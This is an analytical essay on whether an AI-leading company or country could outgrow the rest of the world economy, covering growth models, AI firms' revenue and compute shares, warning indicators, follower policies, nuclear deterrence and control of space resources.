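growth rate of technology = (K^a × C^b)^λ × A^(−β)

K is the physical capital an actor produces, C is its cognitive labour and A is its current technology. The exponents a and b add up to 1 and give the relative importance of production and thinking. λ reflects the advantage of doing research in sequence, and β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find.

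Suppose the company and the rest of the world have the same technology, but the others produce 1,600 times as much capital. To improve its robots as quickly as they do, the company needs 1,600^(a/b) times as much cognitive labour:

| Weight on production (a) | Cognitive advantage the company needs |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 12-fold |
| 0.5 | 1,600-fold |
| 0.75 | 4 billion-fold |

Davidson thought a six-month lead might bring 1,000 times as many researchers, thinking four times faster. That advantage would be enough if production and thinking mattered equally, but far too small if production had a weight of 0.75. Davidson doesn't say how much weight production should have, so the formula can't settle the disagreement, although it shows where the disagreement comes from.

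Davidson worked through a simple model of the race and found the scenario more plausible than he had thought, but said he would still bet against the company on economic grounds alone. That seems right, since a six-month lead is enough only if the number of robots doubles every month from the start and its growth then keeps accelerating.

### Kokotajlo's trading company

Kokotajlo is more confident. He thinks one company could outgrow everyone else combined by trading with them. It would sell ordinary profitable products and use the cash to buy raw materials and physical labour. (His examples of products, from a similar scenario about a country, are drugs, video games, films and consulting.) With those inputs, it would build new industrial technology for its own use. Once it had enough factories that could reproduce themselves, its cash would be "basically worthless", because it could make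 what it needed.

Kokotajlo thinks the sellers could not use their earnings to catch up. The company would keep its best AI and machines, sell the second best, and face no serious competition from the third best. It would also need to buy only enough materials and labour to get its own machines started, which would cost far less than $400 trillion of capital.

The plan still depends on how quickly those machines multiply. Kokotajlo puts the chance at between 5 and 50 percent that superintelligent AI designs "nanobots", tiny machines that can build things, and gets them working in less than three months. Davidson agreed that the chance was above 5 percent. The company would run experiments in parallel in perhaps thousands of laboratories. If this happened, the machines would multiply far faster than estimates based on today's factories suggest, but nobody has built such machines.

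Kokotajlo also expects a company with a lead of three to six months to find ways to hold back its domestic rivals. Some would be illegal. Another would be to persuade the government to merge the companies' computing power into one national project to beat China. The leading company's models would run on most of the chips, or its executives would be in charge. Davidson found it plausible that a company would sabotage its rivals, but suspected that he and Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about how good AI would be at persuasion and strategy.

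### Why a company may coordinate better than a country

A country has to stop its own firms from selling technology that foreign buyers will copy, because the seller bears little of the future loss. A company that makes both the AI and the robots would bear that loss, so it has its own reason to refuse the sale. Davidson therefore expects the spread of technology to be less of a problem for a company than for a country.

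He thinks this is also a problem for the idea that a country would outgrow the world. If no single company pulls away, several companies must be sharing in the growth, and it isn't obvious why they would all be American. ASML and TSMC would also have a lot to offer, unless the US government shut them out.

But a company can keep its best technology to itself only if it can afford to, and today's AI companies have enormous bills. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts the purchase commitments and leases of Anthropic, the maker of Claude, at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing. About $70.7 billion of this is due in the year after September 2026, and some contracts require payment even if Anthropic doesn't use the capacity. A company with bills like these needs customers, but it could follow Kokotajlo's plan and sell them its second-best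 models, provided those were still better than its competitors' best.

### Revenue in late 2026

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, up from $1.38 billion a year earlier (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50 percent to $10 billion in the same quarter (The Information, *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*).

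Companies also report a run rate, which converts recent sales into a yearly figure. Anthropic's was about $81 billion at the end of October. OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

| | Run rate | As a share of world output | Doublings needed to match current world output |
|---|---|---|---|
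| Anthropic | $81 billion | 0.06% | 10.6 |
| OpenAI | $50 billion | 0.04% | 11.3 |

These figures overstate the companies' size, since revenue, unlike value added, includes what they pay other firms for inputs. In the second quarter, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully 2026). Because it rents most of that computing, much of the $5.6 billion counts as its suppliers' output. Its value added was therefore closer to half of its revenue, so it needs about one more doubling than the table shows.

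Anthropic's revenue grew 47 percent from the second quarter to the third. At that pace, it would double every 5.4 months, or 10.6 times in a little under five years. But Anthropic's growth has slowed since the first quarter, when its run rate more than tripled, and OpenAI's run rate did not grow in October and November. To reach half of world output through sales alone, an AI company would also have to collect about half the value of everything its customers produced, far more than innovators have usually kept. It would need production of its own well before it reached that size.

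### Factories, cash and market value

Anthropic owns very little physical capital. Tully reports that the company spent only $482 million on capital expenditures in the first half of 2026, although it has started to buy its own chips for some data centres. That $482 million would have to double nearly 20 times to reach $400 trillion.

It could raise much more money than that. Anthropic had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before it went public in November, when it raised another $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The total of about $203 billion is not far short of the $250 billion in Davidson's later scenario, though Anthropic needs much of it for computing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the whole world now spends about $1 trillion a year on AI chips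 and data centres, which is the amount in Davidson's original scenario.

Anthropic's IPO valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Even if Anthropic could exchange all its shares for physical capital at that price, it would get less than 0.4 percent of the world's physical capital. The price also suggests that investors don't expect the company to outgrow the world. If outgrowing the world would make it worth at least $400 trillion, a value of $1.5 trillion implies at most about a 0.4 percent chance of that happening, before discounting for the years investors would have to wait. This is weak evidence, because investors may not have considered the scenario, or may doubt that ordinary shareholders would get the proceeds.

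### Computing power and close competitors

AI companies are much closer to dominating the world's computing power than its economic output. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the five leading American developers used at the end of 2025, expressed as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. The last column assumes that the chips operating worldwide were equivalent to 16 million H100s, Epoch AI's reference estimate.

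| Developer | H100 equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 4% |

OpenAI would need to double its computing power three times relative to everyone else's to have half of the total. It has quadrupled its computing power each year while the world's total has tripled, and at those rates it would reach half in a little over five years. Epoch AI calculates that OpenAI and Anthropic together could go from 20 to about 80 percent of the total in five years if both grew that fast. After that, they could keep quadrupling only if the world more than doubled its spending on AI hardware every year, which would require much faster economic growth.

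Most of these companies would also have to get the chips from someone else. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic rents from Google and SpaceX, which both develop competing AI, and has committed to spend about $121.3 billion with Google alone. A company trying to build a monopoly would have to persuade its own rivals to keep supplying it. Google depends less on rivals because it owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, though about half of that goes to its cloud business.

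The five American developers' computing power differs by at most a factor of three, and Chinese companies stay close with far less money. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Yet the best open-weight model, from China's Z.ai, is only six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking tasks.

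The first of Davidson's two steps may nevertheless be starting. Rijo reports that Anthropic warned in its November filing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". If AI is speeding up Anthropic's research that much, the lead Anthropic gains will last only until its competitors get a similar boost. At the end of 2025, each of the other four American developers had at least half as much computing power as Anthropic, and two of them had more than Anthropic.

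## How much warning would there be, and what could others still do?

If the leader's growth advantage were large but steady, other countries would have years to react. RAND's benchmark is a growth gap of about 26 percentage points a year, or 23 with continuous compounding. At that pace, a leader with a quarter of world output would reach a third in about 2 years, half about 3 years later, and 90 percent nearly 10 years after that.

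Superexponential growth makes the later stages much shorter. The table compares three cases in which the leader reaches half of world output at the same time. In the second, the growth gap starts at 19 percentage points and doubles after every three doublings of the ratio of the leader's output to everyone else's, in line with Davidson and Hadshar's estimate. In the third, the gap starts at 14 percentage points and doubles each time that ratio doubles, much as in Davidson's hyperbolic equation.

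| Leader's share of world output | Years at a constant gap | Years if the gap doubles every three doublings | Years if it doubles every doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 90% | 14.3 | 10.4 | 6.9 |
| 99% | 24.8 | 13.2 | 7.1 |

If other governments took two years to agree on a response after the leader reached half, its share would have risen to 61 percent in the first case, 65 in the second and 86 in the third.

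No large economy has a growth gap anywhere near 14 points today, and the American gap is slightly negative. Binder expects total production to take several years to double while a country builds its first automated factories. This slow period would probably be the longest warning that others get, but it is also when the leader would look least threatening.

### Would world output show it in time?

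Christiano proposed that AI's transformation of the economy would count as gradual if world output doubled over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Many people adopted this as the definition of a "slow takeoff", as Kokotajlo (2020) notes in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. A four-year doubling requires average growth of 19 percent a year, about six times the current rate.

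Even growth that passes this test could seem sudden. The forum post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* adds AI output to human output and assumes that AI output triples every year. In the next table, human output stays at 100. To see what this would mean for one country, suppose the leader produces all of the AI output and a quarter of the human output.

| Year | AI output | World output | World growth | Leader's share |
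|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | | 25.9% |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2.4% | 27.7% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7.1% | 32.5% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% | 43.8% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% | 81.3% |

World output almost doubles in the first four years, and a little ordinary growth in human output would complete the doubling. Output then doubles again in year 5, so this takeoff counts as slow by Christiano's test. But the leader passes half of world output before the four-year doubling is over. The test measures how fast the world economy is growing, and a follower also needs to know where the growth is happening.

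Kokotajlo objects that the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, could come before any sign appears in output. For a follower, the equivalent would be the time when it can no longer stop the leader from pulling away.

Kokotajlo gives several reasons why output might lag. Companies need years to design new products and build factories for them, so world growth could jump from 3 percent a year to 300 percent without a period at 30 percent in between. The first human-level AI might cost $10,000 per hour of thought, too expensive to transform the economy but cheap for an organisation that wanted political influence. In a cold war between superpowers, most of the best AI research might not be for sale. Kokotajlo also points out that European powers dominated the oceans and ruled most of the Americas by 1700, while world output was still on its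 ancient trend and didn't accelerate much until around 1850.

Kokotajlo isn't certain of this order of events, and says the point of no return could come years after growth accelerates. His argument is strongest for takeovers by force or political influence. A country that takes over by outgrowing everyone else can't hide its output forever, because its power comes from that output. But it could hide the early stages. Davidson thinks a leader would have to keep its technology from spreading, and technology that nobody can buy adds little to GDP.

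Regulation could have a similar effect. The post *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* describes the view that governments will keep most AI from changing sectors such as housing and medicine. In that case, very capable AI could exist for some time without making everybody rich.

Official statistics add a delay. The United States normally publishes its first estimate of a quarter's GDP about a month after the quarter ends, then revises it in each of the next two months and again in later years. The first estimate therefore describes production that took place, on average, two and a half months earlier. With a growth gap of 23 points, the leader gains only about 5 percent on everyone else in that time. If its output doubled every month, it would grow almost sixfold over the same period.

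Revisions are a bigger problem at the start. They can change a quarter's annualised growth rate by a percentage point or more, which is enough to obscure the first year's growth in the table above. By the third year, growth reaches 20 percent, which is too high for any ordinary revision to hide.

Followers can still use output to judge when they have probably waited too long. In the comments on *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, one reader suggested half of world GDP as an upper bound, because an actor with that much could probably take over by direct military force. The point of no return would then come some time before an actor reached half. Kokotajlo replied that one might find better measures by listing the abilities that could give one side a decisive lead and tracking each separately.

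### What would show earlier?

A leader would need computing power, electricity and robots before it could produce most of the world's goods. Some of these are easier to observe than others.

| Indicator | What a rise could mean | Published today? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI computing power | The leader is gaining research capacity | Yes, as estimates from Epoch AI |
| Electricity generation | It is building data centres and factories | Yes, monthly in the United States and China |
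| Robot production | It is replacing physical labour | Yes, though worldwide figures are yearly |
| Share of output reinvested | It is putting growth ahead of consumption | Yes, with the same delays as GDP |
| Share of AI research done by AI | Its software may be improving itself | Only in occasional company disclosures |
| Gap between internal and released models | Its real lead is longer than it appears | Not regularly |

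The most detailed public data are on computing power. American buyers acquired 72 percent of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022, and 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI figures in a Taiwanese news report, 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 percent of the computing power, because more of its chips are weaker models. Epoch AI estimated these shares from customs records, which it could do because nearly all advanced AI chips are packaged in Taiwan.

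The United States has thus had a majority of new computing power for years without increasing its share of world output, so such a majority is a poor warning sign on its own. It would be more worrying if one country's computing power, electricity and robots all started growing much faster than everyone else's. In Binder's build-out, for example, electricity generation at first doubles in about four years. That growth of 19 percent a year would be extraordinary for a large country and visible in monthly figures.

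The world's computing power doubles about every seven months, so estimates soon go out of date. Individual sites are harder to track than the total. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that, as of July 2026, Epoch AI's tracker listed more than 60 very large data centres, finished or under construction, with capacity equal to about 27 percent of the world's deployed AI computing power. Outsiders therefore have a much better idea of how many chips a country has than of where they all are or what they are used for.

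A high reinvestment rate can also be a misleading warning sign. China invests around 40 percent of its GDP, about twice the American share, but its growth has been slowing. A high rate would be a much stronger sign if robots and AI were doing most of the work, because investment would then add workers as well as machines.

Governments may know more than the public about what happens inside AI companies. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, expects China to watch American AI closely and doubts that American security could prevent this. It also says that more of China's influential figures seem to doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. China could therefore have accurate information about an American model and still not take it as a warning.

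Sytsma recommends watching for signs that a lead has begun to reinforce itself, rather than waiting for AI to reach a particular milestone. The signs include how fast AI use is growing, how heavily countries invest in hardware, and how much developers learn from the use of their AI. The first two are at least partly measurable. Nobody publishes a good measure of the third, although the RAND model's results depend heavily on it.

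### What late action achieves in RAND's model

In RAND's simulations with self-reinforcing technology, the runs that reach a 100-fold income gap do so in about 10 years on average. The other extreme cases usually take longer. Sytsma tests whether a follower could change the outcome by adopting a policy once the leader is five times richer and keeping it for the rest of the 20 years.

One policy, "full-stack denial", combines tight controls on advanced computing with restrictions on supply chains and construction. Its medium version reduces both learning by doing and reinvestment in hardware by 20 percent, makes hardware shortages 40 percent more restrictive, and lowers λ_x, the rate at which the technology gap compounds, by 0.04.

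The other policy, "ecosystem containment", is meant to limit the use of the leader's AI in other countries through technical standards, certification and government purchasing rules. Its medium version reduces the effect of better technology on deployment by 20 percent and learning by doing by 10 percent. The strong version of each policy makes changes 1.5 times as large as the medium version does.

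The percentages below are the shares of extreme cases in which the gap no longer reaches 100-fold by year 20. The delays are averages for the cases that still reach it.

| Policy | Self-reinforcing cases averted | Delay | Other cases averted | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 0.4 years | 30.1% | 2.6 years |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 0.9 years | 67.5% | 4.9 years |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 1.3 years | 92.8% | 6.9 years |
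| Strong containment | 0.8% | 0.1 years | 19.3% | 1.3 years |

Strong denial averts about 15 percent of all the extreme cases. It looks very effective in the last two columns, but these cover only about 80 runs, compared with 1,942 runs with self-reinforcing technology.

The 11.5 percent figure depends mainly on how far Sytsma assumes the policy can lower λ_x. Positive values of λ_x in the simulations are spread evenly between 0 and 0.50. Strong denial lowers λ_x by 0.06, which brings 12 percent of those values below zero. A policy that lowered λ_x by 0.25 would bring half of them below zero and would probably avert many more cases. The result therefore shows only that policies of this size would fail against an intelligence explosion, not that real policies would.

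A five-fold gap is also a very late point to begin. If the two blocs have equal populations, the leader already produces 83 percent of their combined output. With no other feedback, the gap would reach 100-fold in about four more years if λ_x is 0.25, and in about two if it is 0.50.

A follower with a fifth of the leader's income probably couldn't carry out full-stack denial unless it still controlled something the leader couldn't make or buy elsewhere. The United States and its allies have used a similar policy against China, but they did so while controlling most of the chip supply chain.

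In the self-reinforcing cases, strong denial averts about 25 percent of 100-fold gaps if it begins early, more than twice as many as if it begins at the five-fold point. Sytsma concludes that when a follower acts may matter more than how forcefully, and warns that a follower that waits for certainty may act too late.

Sytsma's numbers support early action, but it is less clear whether acting early matters more than acting strongly. In the cases without self-reinforcing technology, strong denial works about equally well at a range of early starting points, while at the five-fold point the share averted is 30 percent with weak denial and 93 percent with strong denial. A follower would want to act both early and strongly, but if it had to choose, it would need to know whether the leader's technology was reinforcing itself, which is hard to tell from outside.

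### What followers could do

Followers could combine their economies. As the Forethought essay notes, a bloc of all other countries could outgrow the United States if it had access to similar AI. But by Epoch AI's figures, such a bloc would have only about a third as much recently acquired computing power as the United States. It would have plenty of factories and workers, but would need access to American AI or many more chips of its own.

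Some of the best-placed members might join the leader instead. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue that democracies have a narrow window to pull ahead and call for them to build AI infrastructure together. Such a coalition would leave China with fewer rich partners and keep many of the most important chip suppliers out of any bloc formed against the United States.

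Suppliers could also refuse to sell the leader what it needs, a possibility that Kokotajlo set aside in the exchange about the Forethought essay. An embargo would hurt the leader most before it had built its own substitutes. If an embargo delayed the leader by six months while others kept going, a six-month lead would be gone. Getting every important supplier to take part would be difficult, because each would lose its best customer and any that broke the embargo could charge a very high price.

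Followers could instead threaten an embargo to bargain for a share of the gains. They might ask for stakes in the leading AI companies or a fixed percentage of the leader's income. If the leader produced 90 percent of world output and paid followers 30 percent of that, they would have 37 percent of world income. Their bargaining power would be greatest early on, but the largest payments would come much later, when the leader no longer needed anything from them.

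### Why a visible shift in power can lead to war

Political scientists call this a commitment problem. It is one of their main explanations for preventive war, in which a country attacks because it expects to be weaker later. A country that could see a rival outgrowing it might consider such a war.

Suppose a follower has 40 percent of world output and expects to fall to 10 percent. If it attacked now, it would end up with 30 percent after the damage. Both sides would be better off if the leader promised the follower 30 percent of world income forever, because they would avoid the damage of a war. But once the leader has 90 percent of output, it may be able to break its promise without much risk. A follower that expects this might attack now instead of accepting the deal.

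Growth makes such a war less attractive in one respect. If the world economy grew tenfold, a country whose share fell from 30 percent to 10 percent would still have more than three times its current income. A government that cared only about its people's income would therefore have little reason to fight, but one that feared for its independence still might, because its safety depends on its strength relative to the leader's.

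Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and conclude that the probability of a preventive war is low in absolute terms. They think a country is more likely to start such a war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining a monopoly. If they are right, the leader may be a greater danger than the countries it is leaving behind, and a follower about to catch up could be at particular risk of attack.

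Governments' beliefs may matter more than the true balance of power. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller argues that a country might attack because it wrongly thinks a rival is about to gain a decisive weapon. In the same collection, James Fearon argues that economic growth would give a country little military advantage over a nuclear-armed one. If leaders believed this, they would have much less reason to launch a preventive attack.

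Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about whether faster progress would make this danger worse. Kreps thinks the riskiest time is a long period of uncertainty before AGI, when each side has to guess what the other can do. A faster and more open race might therefore be safer. Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because companies and governments under pressure neglect safety and security. For a contest in economic growth, Kreps's argument is a reason to publish good data on computing power and factories. But accurate data could also convince a follower that it was about to fall permanently behind.

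Mueller describes three ways a country can make an attack less likely. It can protect or hide its AI facilities, threaten to retaliate, or offer rivals benefits such as shared technology. Protecting or hiding facilities can make rivals more suspicious, and threats work badly against sabotage that nobody can trace. Sharing technology gives rivals a reason to accept the leader's rise, but it also slows the leader's attempt to outgrow them.

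Some strategists have proposed that countries deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to disable the AI projects of any country that gets too close. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* doubts that such a threat is credible. Without using nuclear weapons, neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory, and neither could be sure enough of the other's progress to justify a war. There is also no obvious point at which to attack. Choosing one would be even harder if the threat were meant to stop economic growth, because a country whose share of world output rises from 49 to 51 percent is doing the same things it did the year before.

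Followers could also prepare to live alongside a leader whose economy is much larger. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to make its AI systems more resilient and to develop defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons, whatever the outcome of the AI race. A follower could similarly make its power grid, communications and armed forces more resilient. That would not slow the leader's growth, but it would give the follower less reason to start a war over it.

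## Would producing most of the world's output give control, and would it last?

The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dictate to either. Sam Winter-Levy, a national security researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, raised this objection with Davidson after the essay appeared. Russia and North Korea have nuclear weapons and can threaten to use them over anything they care about enough.

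A leader with 90 percent of world output would have an economy nine times as large as everyone else's combined, which is a smaller advantage than the United States already has over Russia. The leader would need 99.9 percent of world output to match the advantage the United States has over North Korea.

Winter-Levy argues that before nuclear weapons, a country's ability to resist coercion depended on the size of its economy, because a rich and populous country could field bigger and better forces. That changed for countries with a second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with a devastating one. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy says that the outcome of disputes between such countries depends less on the balance of power than on the "balance of nerves", meaning which side cares more and will run a higher risk of nuclear war. When a country's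 territory or the survival of its government is at stake, that country usually cares more than its opponent, however poor it is.

The objection is that a leader with 90 percent of world output would not have "complete world domination", which is how Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage. This does not affect Davidson's argument about growth. Davidson agreed that leaving out nuclear deterrence was an oversight.

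But only nine countries have nuclear weapons. More than thirty U.S. allies rely on American nuclear weapons, according to *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power* (Acton and Panda, 2026). If the United States were the leader, those allies would depend for protection on the country that was outgrowing them.

Nuclear weapons are also better at preventing an attack than at winning concessions. The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) draws this distinction between deterring and compelling. North Korea used its nuclear programme as leverage in more than twenty years of negotiations with the United States, and Acton and Panda report that it got only limited concessions, such as energy aid. A follower with nuclear weapons could probably keep its independence but couldn't expect to force the leader to share technology or income.

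### Could a leader disarm its rivals?

Davidson replied that such a large economic lead would bring a large technological lead, which would probably at some point let the leader remove its rivals' ability to strike back. He called this more speculative than the rest of the argument. Another reader argued that a leader with most of its industry and many of its people in space would have little to fear from a nuclear attack on Earth. That might be true eventually, but until most of its people had left, its rivals could still destroy its cities.

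Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, doubt that any leader could be confident enough to try. It would have to destroy a rival's weapons all at once, block the order to launch them, or intercept them in flight, and it couldn't rehearse any of this against the real target. Lalwani imagines telling a president that an AI system has located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president would have to risk the country's survival on the belief that no decoy had fooled the system.

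An attacker that is nearly certain to destroy each of a rival's weapons could still fail to destroy them all. If the rival has 300 weapons and an attack has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, it would destroy all 300 only about 5 percent of the time. Even if the chance were 99.9 percent for each weapon, at least one would survive in about a quarter of attacks. Real failures wouldn't be independent, since one trick that fooled the attacker could save many weapons.

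Strategists disagree about whether an attacker needs to destroy an enemy's entire nuclear arsenal. Many academics think so, because even a tenth of Russia's or China's arsenal would devastate the United States. But American policy has long aimed to limit the damage, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Acton and Panda don't try to settle this, since there has been no nuclear war to learn from.

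The size of the leader's economy matters most for missile defence. According to Acton and Panda, a country can add warheads far more cheaply than its rival can add interceptors. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale 2026) argues that a large lead in AI could reverse this. In the paper's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million. If AI cut the leader's cost per interceptor to $100,000 and the rival's costs stayed the same, each of the rival's missiles would cost ten times as much as the interceptor needed to stop it.

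Growth could strengthen a leader's missile defence even if interceptors didn't get cheaper. At the original prices, a leader with ten times its rival's budget could buy one interceptor for every missile, and a leader with 100 times the budget could buy ten. The comparison with Russia understates what wealth might buy, because the United States has never put anything like its full economic advantage into missile defence. But the interceptors would have to work the first time, and the rival could look for other ways to deliver its weapons.

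Rivals would also use AI to protect their forces. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* argues that AI may help those who hide weapons as much as those who search for them, so decisive leads could be short and hard to recognise. Winter-Levy adds that many countermeasures, such as moving launchers faster, need no advanced technology.

In Winter-Levy's account, deterrence depends most on whether the leader's technology improves faster than its rivals can adapt. Rivals would see a leader building a vast missile-defence system, but they might not notice if its AI suddenly got much better at interpreting intelligence the leader already collected. Deterrence is therefore more likely to survive if the leader pulls ahead over a decade by building factories than if it does so in months through an intelligence explosion. Lalwani accepts that a very fast takeoff "could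 really change the calculus".

A leader might also choose not to use such an advantage. The United States had nuclear weapons for four years before the Soviet Union did, but didn't launch a preventive attack. Winter-Levy attributes this partly to American leaders' belief that the public wouldn't tolerate one.

### From output to power

Sytsma's RAND report describes decisive economic advantage as a "structural capacity for dominance", separate from any intention to use it.

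Political scientists have long argued about how to measure that capacity. Beckley (2018) argues in *The power of nations* that GDP exaggerates the power of poor, populous countries because they must spend so much of their output on feeding, policing and protecting their own people. He prefers to measure what is left over, and finds that such net measures predict the outcomes of conflicts better than GDP does. China in 1820, which had the world's largest economy but little industry, is the kind of case he has in mind.

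Beckley multiplies GDP by GDP per person as a rough index of net resources, according to ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a discussion of the book he published the same year. China's economy is about a third larger than America's at purchasing power parity, but China has about four times as many people. The United States is therefore a little over twice as powerful as China on Beckley's index, or about nine times as powerful if GDP is measured at market prices.

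An AI-driven boom would raise this index quickly. If a country's output grew tenfold and its population stayed the same, its score would rise 100-fold. But a country trying to outgrow the world would be reinvesting most of its output, leaving much less for consumption and arms. Doubling output every two years could require it to reinvest about 80 percent. If it produced 60 percent of world output, it would then have only 12 percent of world output left. The rest of the world would have 32 percent left if it reinvested a fifth of its output. At those rates, the leader would need to produce 80 percent of world output just to have as much left as everyone else combined.

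This gives followers a reason to act before the leader gets that far, but doing so wouldn't be very safe. The leader might quickly switch its robot factories to making weapons, and its weapons would probably be better than theirs.

Even overwhelming superiority doesn't guarantee political control. Winter-Levy points to Vietnam and Afghanistan, where the United States had far better technology than its opponents and lost after many years. But American casualties and the cost of the wars did much to end public support for them. A leader that could use robots to occupy a country without risking its own people might stay much longer.

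### When technology stops improving

A leader might also lose its majority without anyone opposing it, because other countries could keep catching up after it reached the limits of technology. Suppose the leader stopped growing with 90 percent of world output, while everyone else's combined output kept doubling every year. The others would match the leader in a little over three years. If the leader had 99 percent, they would take less than seven years.

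Other countries might overtake the leader once they all have the same technology, because output would then depend on how much energy, land and material each one controls. The United States has about 6 percent of the world's land. If sunlight falling on land were the final constraint, its share of world output would drift from a quarter today towards 6 percent. To keep a majority of world output, the leader would have to gain control of more resources before the others caught up.

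### Taking resources in space

Davidson's second argument in the Forethought essay is that the leader could take resources nobody owns yet. He mentions the high seas and patents, but the largest prize is the energy of the sun. The fraction of sunlight that reaches Earth is

r² / (4d²)

where r is Earth's radius, about 6,400 kilometres, and d is its distance from the sun, about 150 million kilometres. That comes to one part in 2.2 billion. Davidson suggests that harnessing all of it could raise output about a billionfold, if there were enough raw materials to build the collectors.

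Suppose a leader with 90 percent of world output takes 90 percent of the solar system's energy. When the others catch up technologically, they have only a ninth of the leader's energy, so the leader permanently keeps its 90 percent of output even though its technological lead was temporary. If its rivals stayed on Earth, the leader would need much less of the sun's energy. A thousandth of one percent of the sun's output is 22,000 times the energy of all the sunlight that reaches Earth.

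It is less clear whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take more than 90 percent of the resources in space. Davidson raises this question and leaves it open. Other countries might insist on their 40 percent, especially if they expected to be at the leader's mercy otherwise. The leader might persuade them to accept less by credibly promising to respect their sovereignty, or it might reach the resources first.

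A short head start could be enough. If both sides' space industries grow at the same rate and each side keeps whatever it reaches, the leader's advantage has to rise from 1.5:1 to 9:1. That takes 2.6 doublings, so the leader would have to start 2.6 years earlier if space industry doubled every year, or 2.6 months earlier if it doubled every month. By the same logic, a smaller economy that launched self-replicating machines first could beat a larger one. A 60 percent share of world output would matter mainly if it helped the leader launch sooner or stop others from launching.

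Davidson suggested to Kokotajlo that lagging countries with plenty of money could buy AI and advanced machines and settle space themselves. Kokotajlo replied that the leader wouldn't sell them anything they could use for that, because it would want the stars for itself.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which the United States, Russia and China have all joined, formally forbids much of this. Under it, space, including the moon and other celestial bodies, is "not subject to national appropriation", and all countries are free to use it. But the treaty lets a country keep jurisdiction over the objects it launches. A leader could surround the sun with its own solar collectors without claiming the space they occupied, although other countries could object that this left them no room. The treaty doesn't clearly settle who owns material mined in space, and an American law of 2015 gives American citizens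 rights to what they extract.

A country can also leave the treaty with a year's notice. In that year, an industry that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold. No international police force could make the leader comply, so the treaty would bind the leader only if other countries could punish a violation.

Nuclear deterrence would help little here. A country can credibly threaten nuclear war to defend its territory, but hardly to stop a rival from building solar collectors millions of kilometres away, at least until it sees them as a threat to its survival. The leader could therefore make its advantage permanent without doing any of the things that nuclear weapons deter best.

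### The splitting problem

A bloc that outgrew the rest of the world would still have to stay united. If 51 of Davidson's 100 equal parties outgrew the other 49, then 26 of those 51 could outgrow the other 25. The same split could repeat, leaving groups of 14, 8, 5, 3 and finally 2, neither of which could outgrow the other.

Nobody gains from this on average. Each party starts with 1 percent of output, and a 51 percent chance of joining a group whose members each get one 51st of everything still gives it an expected share of 1 percent. A party that dislikes risk should therefore refuse to start.

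But the process may stop earlier if everyone looks ahead. Suppose each party joins a breakaway only if it knows it won't be dropped later. A group of two is stable, but a group of three isn't, because two can leave the third behind. A group of four is stable, because a breakaway needs three members, and one of them would know that it would be dropped next. By the same reasoning, the stable sizes are 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. So 64 of the 100 parties could leave 36 behind and then stay together out of self-interest.

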